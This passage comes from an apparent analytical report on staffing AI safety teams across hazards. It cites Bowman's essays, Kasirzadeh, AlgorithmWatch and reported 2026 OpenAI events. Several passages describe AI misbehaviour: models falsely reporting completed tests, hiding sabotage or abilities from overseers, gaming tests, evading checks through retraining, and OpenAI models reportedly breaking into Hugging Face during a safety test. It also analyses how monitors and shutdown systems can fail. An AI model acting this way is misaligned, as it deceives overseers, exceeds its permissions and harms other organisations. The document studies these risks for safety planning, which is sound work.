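The table gives the lead a reason to move specialists away from work on invented facts. The case for moving them to emotional dependence is at least as strong as the case for moving them to alignment, because customers will pay for a model that follows instructions. Replaceability therefore supports working on neglected hazards, some of which are peripheral, but it doesn't show that the work would succeed. If a company that profits from heavy use ignores its own specialists, as it may, the marginal return is low even though nobody else is doing the work.

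A product team won't automatically be able to replace safety researchers. Experienced specialists are scarce, and the team might hide a fault without removing its cause. A lab could test this by making the product team responsible for the model's invented facts for one release and seeing whether the error rate rises.

Some people extend the argument from companies' incentives to public alarm. When models cause visible accidents, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. Accidents then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls again. OpenAI's decision to add costly monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in fits the first part of this cycle. If the cycle is strong, preventing a visible accident may achieve little in the long run, because the accident would have led to more safety work. Long-range research doesn't have this problem, since it barely affects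 how many accidents people see.

Delaying some safeguards until models are capable enough to take over would be reckless. Some people conclude that developers should do this so that smaller accidents can persuade governments to act, but the people hurt in those accidents haven't agreed to take part, and governments may respond badly or not at all. Developers would also have to know when their models were about to become too dangerous, which is hard to tell from tests that a model can game.

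### How teams drift towards easier work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose approach Soares praised for attacking the actual problem, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field selects for researchers who work on easy problems. He adds that newcomers also tend to drift towards these problems on their own. Soares similarly complains about people who study features of current models that he thinks have little to do with the difficulties ahead.

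The argument assumes that people do more of whatever lets them show results, and that problems which are easy to measure and finish produce results sooner. If so, effort will shift towards those problems even if everyone agrees that a harder one matters more. The organisation then has to assign people to the hard problem and protect them from pressure to show results quickly.

But choosing a tractable problem is often right, as the marginal-return rule implies. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend weighing how much progress extra work would bring, and say that a problem with measurable benchmarks is more likely to be tractable. Researchers also sometimes solve a hard problem by working on easier, related ones, so a team that spends a year on a modest problem may not have drifted from the decisive one. Counts of published papers can't show whether it has, since they would look much the same either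 way.

A team's own records could provide better evidence. Drift would be fairly clear if several of these were true:

- Staff move to a hazard when someone publishes a benchmark for it, although nobody's estimate of its harm or difficulty has changed.
- Hard projects end without a written reason, while easier ones continue after their results have stopped affecting any decision.
- Specialists who rank the projects by importance, without knowing how each is going, produce an order very different from the one in the time records.
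- Safety scores improve only as fast as the models' general abilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compared how accurately image classifiers label pictures with a safety measure, how well they detect unusual inputs. The two were correlated, so a team could report progress on safety when it had only made the model more capable in general. They advise researchers to measure general ability alongside safety and check whether a method improves safety more than a general improvement in the model would. If it doesn't, the team may have spent its time on safety gains that would have come anyway as models improved.

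Other records would count against drift, for example if they showed that the team stopped a hard project because a trial failed, wrote down why, and returned to it when a new method appeared. So far, the public case for drift rests mainly on researchers' impressions of their own field. Other researchers dispute those impressions, saying that their colleagues care about the main problem and would want to know if their work couldn't help with it.

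### What one safety lead left out

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, has been unusually open about what he would leave to others. His essay *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what a developer must accomplish for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. The essay isn't company policy, and he says most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points.

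Bowman's checklist covers a period of preparation, a period when AI can replace people in any remote job, and a period when AI is far more capable than people. During preparation, he would have staff maintain a few draft safety cases and prioritize much of their technical work by how likely it is to contribute to one. Developers must then solve the core problems of alignment, or something almost as hard, before the third period begins. He lists no tasks for that period because he expects the company will already have made its most important decisions and probably couldn't recover from a major error.

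Bowman leaves society-wide problems, such as disruption to the job market, largely to governments and civil society. He says a developer should help but lacks the expertise, authority or legitimacy to deal with them alone. He suggests a small programme on the welfare of AI systems at first and a major effort later. None of his goals is specifically about biased answers, invented facts or emotional dependence. He says his role and background tilt the list towards technical research and catastrophic risks, so these omissions don't show that Anthropic neglects those problems. He makes keeping up with the most advanced AI perhaps the top priority during preparation, because he thinks safety research depends on access to it. Capability research then competes with safety work for the same computing power and management attention.

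His priorities became more specific in Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*. The checklist had called for research into models' internal workings that could support strong assurances of safety. In the essay, he doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, so he prioritizes catching and retraining misaligned models over developing a deeper science of alignment. The "bumpers" are largely independent checks, such as inspecting a model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. He acknowledges that this approach mostly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments that a model is safe, and he expects it to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning.

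Bowman also uses the replaceability argument. He expects ordinary research and development to make models good at difficult research tasks, so he doesn't make that a priority for safety staff. But he says that if commercial work doesn't produce this ability, developing it could become as important as anything else on his list.

Bowman wrote in the essay that developers had not yet failed badly at alignment. That is harder to say now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company during a safety test.

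Concentrating on detection still means staffing several projects. Suppose that every version of a model is misaligned and that each check has an independent 30% chance of missing it. With two checks, 9% of versions pass both, and the chance that at least one version passes over ten rounds of retraining is about 61%. With six checks, the chance over the same ten rounds is below 1%. These figures are too optimistic because real checks often share weaknesses, and Bowman warns that repeated retraining can select for models that evade the checks. A lead who puts all ten people on the single best check would leave the company poorly protected against misaligned models, even with the whole team working on the decisive problem.

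## The case for keeping staff on peripheral hazards

People who want to keep staff on peripheral hazards doubt that anyone knows which problem is decisive well enough to leave the others uncovered. The case for concentrating staff assumes that a team does know. Supporters of broader coverage also argue that small harms can add up to a catastrophe, that developers can learn things from everyday failures that they can't learn from rare disasters, and that people whom AI harms now have a claim on the company however the total harms compare. Some add that much of the harm depends on how customers use a system, which a developer's safety team may never see.

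### Insurance against a wrong ranking

A team that takes everyone off a hazard loses the protection those people provided and its best chance of noticing that the hazard is worse than it thought. The formula for dividing staff leaves out the second loss, but a team lead can estimate it.

Suppose the team of ten believes that emotional dependence causes 40 units of harm a year, but there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 400. If someone is monitoring the hazard, the team learns the true figure within a month. Otherwise it learns after a year, from a lawsuit or a newspaper. If the figure is 400, the team can then move people onto the hazard and prevent 300 units a year. Finding out 11 months earlier would prevent another 275 units, which averages 27.5 after accounting for the one in ten chance. In the earlier worked example, an extra person prevented about 21 units on whichever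 hazard they joined, so a full-time monitor would be worth having.

If the chance of such a large error is only one in twenty, the warning is worth about 14 units, which is less than a full-time watcher's time is worth. But one day a week of that time is worth only about 4 units, and spending it reading complaints might give nearly the same warning.

Errors this large are plausible, since estimates for catastrophic hazards already differ by a factor of about ten. The errors may also be systematic. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, suggests that analysts underrate hazards with long causal chains because short ones are easier to model. In its example, human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges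 that empirical research is needed to show how common this bias is.

Monitoring a hazard is most useful when nobody outside the company would report it. Customers complain about invented facts almost immediately, but a company that stops monitoring for addiction can't count on other AI researchers to catch the mistake. Academics and journalists do discuss addiction, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found only two papers on it at the leading AI conferences.

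This argument justifies little more than watching peripheral hazards, though. The ranking may be just as wrong about the hazard at the top, where an underestimate would do far more harm. Late discovery also matters less if the harm builds slowly and people can recover from it. And watching achieves nothing if even the worst report wouldn't lead anyone to move staff.

### When small harms add up

Even a correct estimate for each hazard can mislead a team if the hazards make one another worse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which she considers the conventional view, is that an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as when a superintelligent system takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. The accumulative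 hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

The damage starts and spreads differently in the two cases. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to nearly everything, and each resource it seized would make it harder to stop. Accumulation has many sources and happens in stages:

1. Many AI systems each do local damage, for example by spreading false information, exposing private data or displacing workers.
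2. The damage spreads to the parts of society most closely connected to each source, but not to everything at once.
3. Damage from different sources interacts. People who have lost their jobs and distrust the news may be easier to manipulate, for instance.
4. Society becomes worse at repairing itself, so new disruptions do more harm, until one of them brings about the collapse.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of smaller AI harms to climate change, where each emission seems minor. She also imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is almost everywhere, and fabricated news has made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust what they hear start to riot, and governments are too busy with their own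 crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario supports work on peripheral hazards less than it first seems to. A cyberattack on power grids triggers the collapse. OpenAI already tracks that hazard, and a developer that prevented the attack would have prevented this version of the collapse. It's also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have fallen without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. She doesn't estimate how likely accumulation is, saying only that there is "no inherent reason" to consider it less plausible than the decisive view.

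Her account does identify a harm that teams miss when they score each hazard separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a major blackout, which would kill 1,000 people if the public believes emergency announcements and 5,000 if it doesn't. If the chance of disbelief is 10%, the expected toll is 14 deaths a year. If false information raises that chance to 30%, the toll rises to 22. A team that counted only the direct victims of false information would miss the extra eight deaths a year.

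But a company's safety staff may not be the right people to prevent those deaths. If the company's model produces a twentieth of the false information, eliminating the model's share would save about 0.4 lives a year, assuming the effect is proportional. The company also sees only its own users, so it can't tell how close society is to breaking point. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies, which is mostly work for governments. Each body would monitor one sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole financial system.

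Developers would still have to report what they see, which might take one person at a small company. A company whose model serves hundreds of millions of people contributes much more to any accumulation of harms and could reasonably assign a team. Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how superintelligent systems could fail. This advice is for the whole research field, but a single developer could act on it with a modest study of how its own hazards interact.

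### What everyday failures can teach

Some failures happen so often that a team can learn from them quickly. If a model has a million conversations a day and fails in one out of every thousand, the team gets 1,000 examples a day and can probably tell within a week whether a fix has worked. Rare disasters give almost no feedback. If the chance of one is 2% a year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one, so five years without a disaster is only weak evidence that the team has reduced the risk. A team that works only on the worst hazards may go a long time without learning whether its work reduces them.

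*Don't just aim for frontier labs*, a mid-2026 essay by a security specialist at a software company, says that incidents with rogue AI agents between January and May 2026 fit very well with a pattern H. W. Heinrich described for industrial accidents in 1931. In that pattern, a few fatal accidents sit at the top of a pyramid, above hundreds of minor accidents and thousands of near misses.

However, a pyramid doesn't show that the accidents at its top and bottom have the same causes. A chemical plant can cut its injury rate by fitting non-slip floors without making an explosion any less likely. Minor failures are informative about severe ones when both would have the same cause. For example, a valve that stuck open at another American reactor was an early warning of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

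For the team of ten, the possibilities might look like this:

| Frequent minor failure | Severe case | Do the lessons carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets the model to write an offensive joke that it should refuse | A user gets it to help with a weapon | Mostly, if both depend on the same safeguards |
| The model reports running a software test that it skipped | The model hides sabotage from its overseers | Partly, until it gets better at hiding |
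| The model invents a legal citation | The model gives a power-station operator confident but wrong advice | Partly, if the operator checks answers as a lawyer would |
| The model gives biased answers about job applicants | A novice gets help with a biological weapon | Hardly at all |

Lessons from minor failures are least likely to apply when the severe case involves a much more capable model. Soares expects methods that work on today's models to stop working as their abilities grow. If he is right, years of practice on minor failures could give a team false confidence. Fixing visible failures can also hide the problem. If training penalizes a model whenever someone catches it claiming work it hasn't done, it may stop making false claims, or make them only where nobody checks. In both cases, the team would record fewer false claims.

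A lead can check whether a fix for a peripheral hazard also helps with a central one by trying it on the most severe version of the problem the team can safely build. For example, a team that has reduced false reports of completed work could test the same fix on a model with a strong incentive to hide sabotage. If the fix doesn't help there, the lead should count only its everyday benefit when deciding how many people to assign to the work.

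Methods for handling peripheral hazards sometimes carry over to central ones, even when the failures have little in common. Kasirzadeh points to research on making models understandable, which people first used to address social harms and which has since developed into the study of advanced models' internal workings. Practice at responding to incidents probably carries over best. A company that takes three weeks to withdraw a model that flatters its users has learned that it can't withdraw a dangerous one in a day. But the people who would handle a severe incident have to take turns handling minor ones, because if a separate team handles those, only that team gains the experience.

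### Claims that don't depend on totals

If a biased model causes a bank to turn someone down for a loan, that person has a complaint even if the developer was working to prevent something worse. AlgorithmWatch bases this argument on rights, favouring approaches to ethics in which benefits to other people can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Calculations of expected harm don't include such limits. In AlgorithmWatch's view, these calculations seem neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad, but they give less weight to dignity and justice, which are harder to express in numbers.

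AlgorithmWatch directs much of its criticism at longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. But one can defend working on the largest hazards without counting future generations. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill in the next few years are alive today, and they have rights too. Suppose a specialist could prevent either 100 unfair loan refusals or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. Both groups have a claim on the company, so the lead can't choose between them just by pointing out that people have rights. The size and seriousness of the harm surely have to matter as well. Comparing harms this way can still justify work on smaller hazards. In the worked example, the best division gave the two smaller hazards about a quarter of the staff.

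Rights are more useful for deciding what a company may sell than for dividing its staff. If nobody has time to check whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, the company can refuse to offer it for lending. This protects applicants from that model without moving anyone off work on weapons hazards. If the company wants the lending business, it has to pay for the check. The amount of work on bias would then depend partly on how many sensitive markets the company enters, not only on how bias ranks against other hazards.

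AlgorithmWatch also objects to who makes the decision. It thinks companies and politicians like abstract, widely shared worries because these seem to have technical solutions and let them avoid the harder work of getting democratic approval. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar point using the work of Deborah Stone, who argues that defining a problem is a political act because it affects what gets attention. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a good example, since it doesn't clearly cover a stolen election, and the voters who would be affected had no say in the definition.

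Asking experts only partly solves this, because most of the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed came from Europe or North America. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to the global South.

The legitimacy of a developer's choices depends on who can challenge them. Keeping two people on bias wouldn't make those choices legitimate, because the developer would have chosen that number too. A company could publish its definition of harm, ask affected groups to dispute it, and answer them in writing. A legislature could also set minimum duties that the company can't trade away.

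AlgorithmWatch suspects that companies like to focus on superintelligence because it doesn't threaten their profits. On this view, business continues as long as AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. OpenAI's costly new monitoring of models in training makes this explanation harder to believe.

AlgorithmWatch's evidence about staffing is also thin. It looked at OpenAI and Anthropic job advertisements in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal impacts than it wanted. Advertisements are a weak guide to existing staff, and the one societal role AlgorithmWatch names is an OpenAI manager for environmental and supply-chain responsibility. It accepts that both companies are right to prioritize tests for biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. So it mainly disagrees with them about misalignment, and a lead who agreed with AlgorithmWatch could still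 keep seven people on weapons.

### Harm that depends on where people use a system

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still miss harm that arises only in a particular workplace. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* describes a "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety work is finished where a product is made. A model that may do little damage drafting a bank's advertisements could treat people unfairly when the bank uses it to score loan applications. The harm depends on the data the bank supplies, what it allows the model to do, and whether a competent person checks the results.

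Older industries have dealt with this by requiring whoever operates the technology to do safety work. Guidance from US banking regulators in 2011 made each bank responsible for managing the risks of the models it uses, including those built by vendors. According to the essay, a small bank can scale its controls down but never to zero, which is much like a staffing floor. Airlines need their own safety-management staff even though Boeing or Airbus built their aircraft. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility similarly. Once its rules on high-risk uses apply, a company that uses AI to score loan applicants will have to provide human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs.

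AlgorithmWatch studied language models around regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against election misinformation didn't effectively recognize and protect regional candidates. A distant developer could easily miss this local problem, but someone who followed those elections would probably have thought to test for it.

A wider view of safety work has fairly broad support. Saxe, who worked on language models and security at Meta until 2026, has criticized the field for treating the model as the central source of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists assessing downstream impacts alongside assessing loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes securing agents as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. The forum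 is an industry body for developers, which benefit if others take on some of the cost, but developers can't control every permission a customer gives an agent.

These arguments mostly support having safety staff at banks and hospitals. They don't show how a developer should divide its own ten people, and only the developer can deal with some hazards. The essay makes an exception for weapons and cyberattacks that could cause mass casualties, because nothing a customer does can replace trained refusals and testing before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so better staffing at OpenAI's customers wouldn't have prevented it.

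The author is also too optimistic about the supply of capable people. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, accepts roughly 4% to 7% of applicants, and the author infers from this that the field is short of funded posts rather than talent. But many of the rejected applicants are probably too junior to work alone, and a bank that hired one as its only AI safety specialist would have nobody to train them.

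For now, a developer can't assume that its customers will find the problems. The essay cites figures showing that 70% of banking firms use AI agents to some extent, while fewer than 12% describe their governance as well defined and resourced. A developer therefore has good reason to keep a small team to warn customers about known weaknesses, collect their incident reports, and pass patterns on to people who can change the model. Drug companies rely on a similar system, in which hospitals and distributors report side effects that the original trials couldn't have found.

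### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of existential-risk research often say it distracts from harms already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats this as one of the three most popular arguments against worrying about such risks. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. The UK House of Lords has made a narrower claim, that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers.

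Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the public becomes distracted. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

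Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed those ratings.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
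| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

(Significance is after the researchers' statistical adjustment.)

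The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the fall didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. If the public set a developer's priorities, it would probably move staff towards present harms.

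This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, at least for people who have just read a few headlines, but it doesn't show the effect of years of news coverage. More importantly for a safety lead, concern about one hazard can rise without concern about another falling, but a team with a fixed number of staff can spend more time on one hazard only by taking time from other work.

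*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* generalizes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Policymakers and executives have limited time, so the House of Lords could be right about them even though the public can worry about both.

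Alarm about catastrophe could also help people who work on present harms. If it persuades a company to hire five more weapons specialists, nobody has to stop working on emotional dependence, and the new staff may build tools that both groups can use. Attention to present harms may in turn help efforts to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Developers that ignore those harms might therefore find less public support for any safety rules.

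Whether work on catastrophic hazards draws staff away from peripheral ones probably depends on whether total safety effort is growing. A company's time records could show this, but surveys of the public can't. If work on weapons increased after an alarming test result, the records would show whether new people did it or existing staff spent less time on emotional dependence.

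## Setting up teams and moving staff when the evidence changes

When an alarming test result comes in, a company needs people who are free to work on it and someone with the authority to move them. It will have both only if it planned for this when it set up its safety teams. A safety lead with ten people could put them all in one team that handles every severe risk. The lead could instead place specialists in separate teams, with biologists joining the people who train the model in science and security experts joining those who run the company's servers. Or the lead could assign seven people to fixed hazards and keep three in reserve for whichever hazard gets worse.

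| Arrangement | What it protects | What it loses | How neglect would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team for all severe risks | Comparison between hazards, and quick transfers | Daily contact with the engineers who build the model | Tests for one hazard get later and thinner while the team deals with another |
| Specialists in separate teams | Expertise, and safeguards that engineers build in early | A group whose job is to compare the hazards | Two teams each assume that the other covers a hazard, or product work fills the specialists' week |
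| Core team with a reserve | Steady work on each hazard, and people to send in an emergency | Some depth, because reserve staff are generalists | The reserve is never free, because managers use it to fill ordinary vacancies |

A shared reserve takes fewer people than keeping spare staff in every team. Suppose each of three hazards has a 20% chance per quarter of an emergency that needs two extra people. Separate teams would each need two spare people, six in total, to be sure of coping. If the emergencies are independent, a shared reserve of two would be enough in about 90% of quarters.

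Worrying results about different hazards may not arrive independently. A new model might produce them on weapons, hacking and autonomy in the same week, just before a launch, and a reserve of two specialists could not investigate most of them. The reserve also needs work that it can drop at a day's notice, such as improving the tools that every test uses. Otherwise the company pays for idle specialists, which few executives would tolerate for long.

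### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

OpenAI has changed its arrangement several times. It promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023. This was a fixed amount, not a permanent share of the company's computing power. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of it after three years.

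Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 with the criticism reported in the title of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He also said that OpenAI hadn't kept its computing promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Decoder's article reports that Altman later reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% to "safety measures". That promise is much looser, because "safety measures" could include the filters on a released product, whereas a team working on one decisive problem could have complained if its chips didn't arrive. No published number shows whether OpenAI kept either version.

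The number of people fell too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up". If so, the number fell by almost half without any executive having to decide on it, and the change might never have appeared in a staffing plan.

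OpenAI also disbanded a team called Mission Alignment, which seems to have succeeded Superalignment, in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, has said that other teams do some of the research of the teams OpenAI dissolved. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports this along with Kolter's account of about 200 people working on safety in several groups. (That number suggests that Glass.ai's earlier count was low, since it would leave only 54 people for Google DeepMind and xAI together.)

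Kolter may well be right that some of the research continues, but a company can check this more precisely by listing a team's projects before dissolving it and writing a new owner and a number of hours beside each. The company has dropped any project with a blank, intentionally or not.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In July 2026, before the dispute over that team began, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

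In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes this as a staff cut ahead of OpenAI's planned share sale, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

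Both sides accept that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Whatever OpenAI calls it, this is close to the second arrangement in the table, with one executive above the specialists. Constantin originally wrote that no single team now has an overview of all the hazards. OpenAI implies that Jain has one, and its Safety Advisory Group still reviews threat models across hazards. But an executive with many other duties has less time than a team to notice that one hazard is being neglected.

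The three areas in OpenAI's statement are the same as its three Tracked Categories. The statement names no leader for long-range autonomy, sandbagging or the other Research Categories. The alignment team may well be responsible for them, but if it isn't, the new structure is weakest on the hazards that have caused OpenAI the most trouble this year.

There are reasonable arguments for the change. A cybersecurity specialist who works beside the engineers can point out a dangerous permission before anyone trains a model with it, whereas a central team might not see it until a launch review. Putting safety and research under Glaese could also speed up decisions, since one person can delay an experiment to free up staff for a safety problem. This arrangement would work badly if that person has research targets to meet and nobody else can overrule them. The organisation chart doesn't show which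 of these is happening. Records of how often and how quickly Jain or Glaese has moved people between hazards would be better evidence.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's culture of trial and error no longer suits what it builds. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He is therefore a good source on how the company prepared its launches, but a less direct one on how it secured its training systems.

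Robinson wants AI developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). He says they now work with "far less redundancy and rigor than this", although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). In an interview, he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight should still be safe because other checks would catch the mistake (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

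One of his examples from OpenAI is a monitoring system that warned staff about a model but failed to shut it down automatically, as it should have. If a person has to respond to every warning, someone must be on duty 168 hours a week. Covering that in 40-hour weeks takes more than four people, or about five with holidays and illness, so a team of ten would need half its staff for this one post. Engineers have to build and test an automatic shutdown, but afterwards the team needs far fewer people on duty at night. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which helps only if a person or an automatic system then acts on it.

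Redundancy also matters when staff are absent or leave. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. If a hazard has only one specialist, its staffing falls below the floor when that person resigns. The team of ten doesn't have enough people to put a second full-time person on every hazard, but it can give each one a deputy who works mainly on something else and has read the files and run the tests at least once.

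OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company says it is tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures add layers of safeguards, but Robinson's complaint is partly about speed, and the added layers also mean more work for the same specialists if launches continue at the same pace.

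### What transferred engineers can do

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there in March. Moving this many engineers can be far faster than hiring, because they already have access to the company's systems and know how they work.

Product engineers should be able to do much of what Robinson wants almost immediately. They can remove permissions that an AI agent doesn't need, isolate test environments from the internet, keep reliable logs, and build the switch that shuts a model down. They can also help with some peripheral hazards. Engineers who have built a chat product are well suited to adding a reminder after three hours of use, or connecting the model to a search tool so that it invents fewer facts.

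Other jobs would take engineers longer to learn. An engineer might need a few months of supervised practice to write good tests of whether an agent breaks its instructions, or to tell a serious alert from a false one. Engineers should do some work only with a specialist in charge. A good programmer can run a test of a model's biological-weapons knowledge but can't judge whether the model's answer would help a novice, and may not recognize when a misaligned model is hiding its abilities.

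Transferred staff need supervision, which limits the benefit of moving them. If 150 newcomers each needed two hours a week from an experienced safety specialist, they would take up 300 hours a week, or the full working time of seven or eight specialists. The company could easily lose more alignment research than it gained in security. It would do better to move whole teams with their managers and give them tasks with a clear end point, such as "no test environment can reach the internet", so that most of their questions go to each other.

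Moving product engineers to safety teams can also reduce safety work elsewhere. Product engineers fix faults that users notice, and some of those faults are safety problems that are not labelled as such. If an engineer who used to remove offensive outputs moves to privacy, the company has reduced its effort on a peripheral hazard, even though its total safety headcount has gone up. The lead can find such cases by asking each engineer what work will stop when they leave.

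### Slowing down to give safety staff time

A company that is short of staff can also give them more time. Constantin reports that in August OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest frontier training run on hold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

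For the team of ten, a two-week delay to a 12-week release cycle adds 20 person-weeks. That equals almost two extra people for the original 12 weeks, and the added work is done by staff who already know the job. A pause in training may also free computing power for safety tests. Executives under commercial pressure are likely to resist a pause unless they have agreed beforehand when to call one.

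Delaying a release and pausing training help with different hazards. A delayed release gives staff longer to test for misuse by customers. It does much less about a model that acts against its instructions inside the company, because employees may already be using it. If the next model is still being trained during the delay, the team also has two models to watch. Pausing training helps more with models that act against their instructions, but it does nothing about products already on sale. Staff who answer messages from users dependent on the current model, for example, would have just as much work.

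A pause can also waste time if the team spends it preparing for the next launch instead of working on the problem that caused it. The shortage will then return when training restarts. It is sensible to write down conditions for resuming work, such as a shutdown system that has worked in ten drills, rather than only a date.

### Bringing in outside assessors

Hiring outside assessors is another way to get scarce expertise. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early models since GPT-4. On 16 November 2026, it went further and signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will assess its internal models and safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives many of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the same four assignments:

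| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-on planned for early 2027 |
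| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's six people alone would provide about 100 person-weeks, almost as much as the team of ten works in a release cycle. The net gain is smaller because OpenAI's staff will have to spend some time explaining systems and preparing data. The Frontier Model Forum says such assessments complement the work of internal teams rather than replace it.

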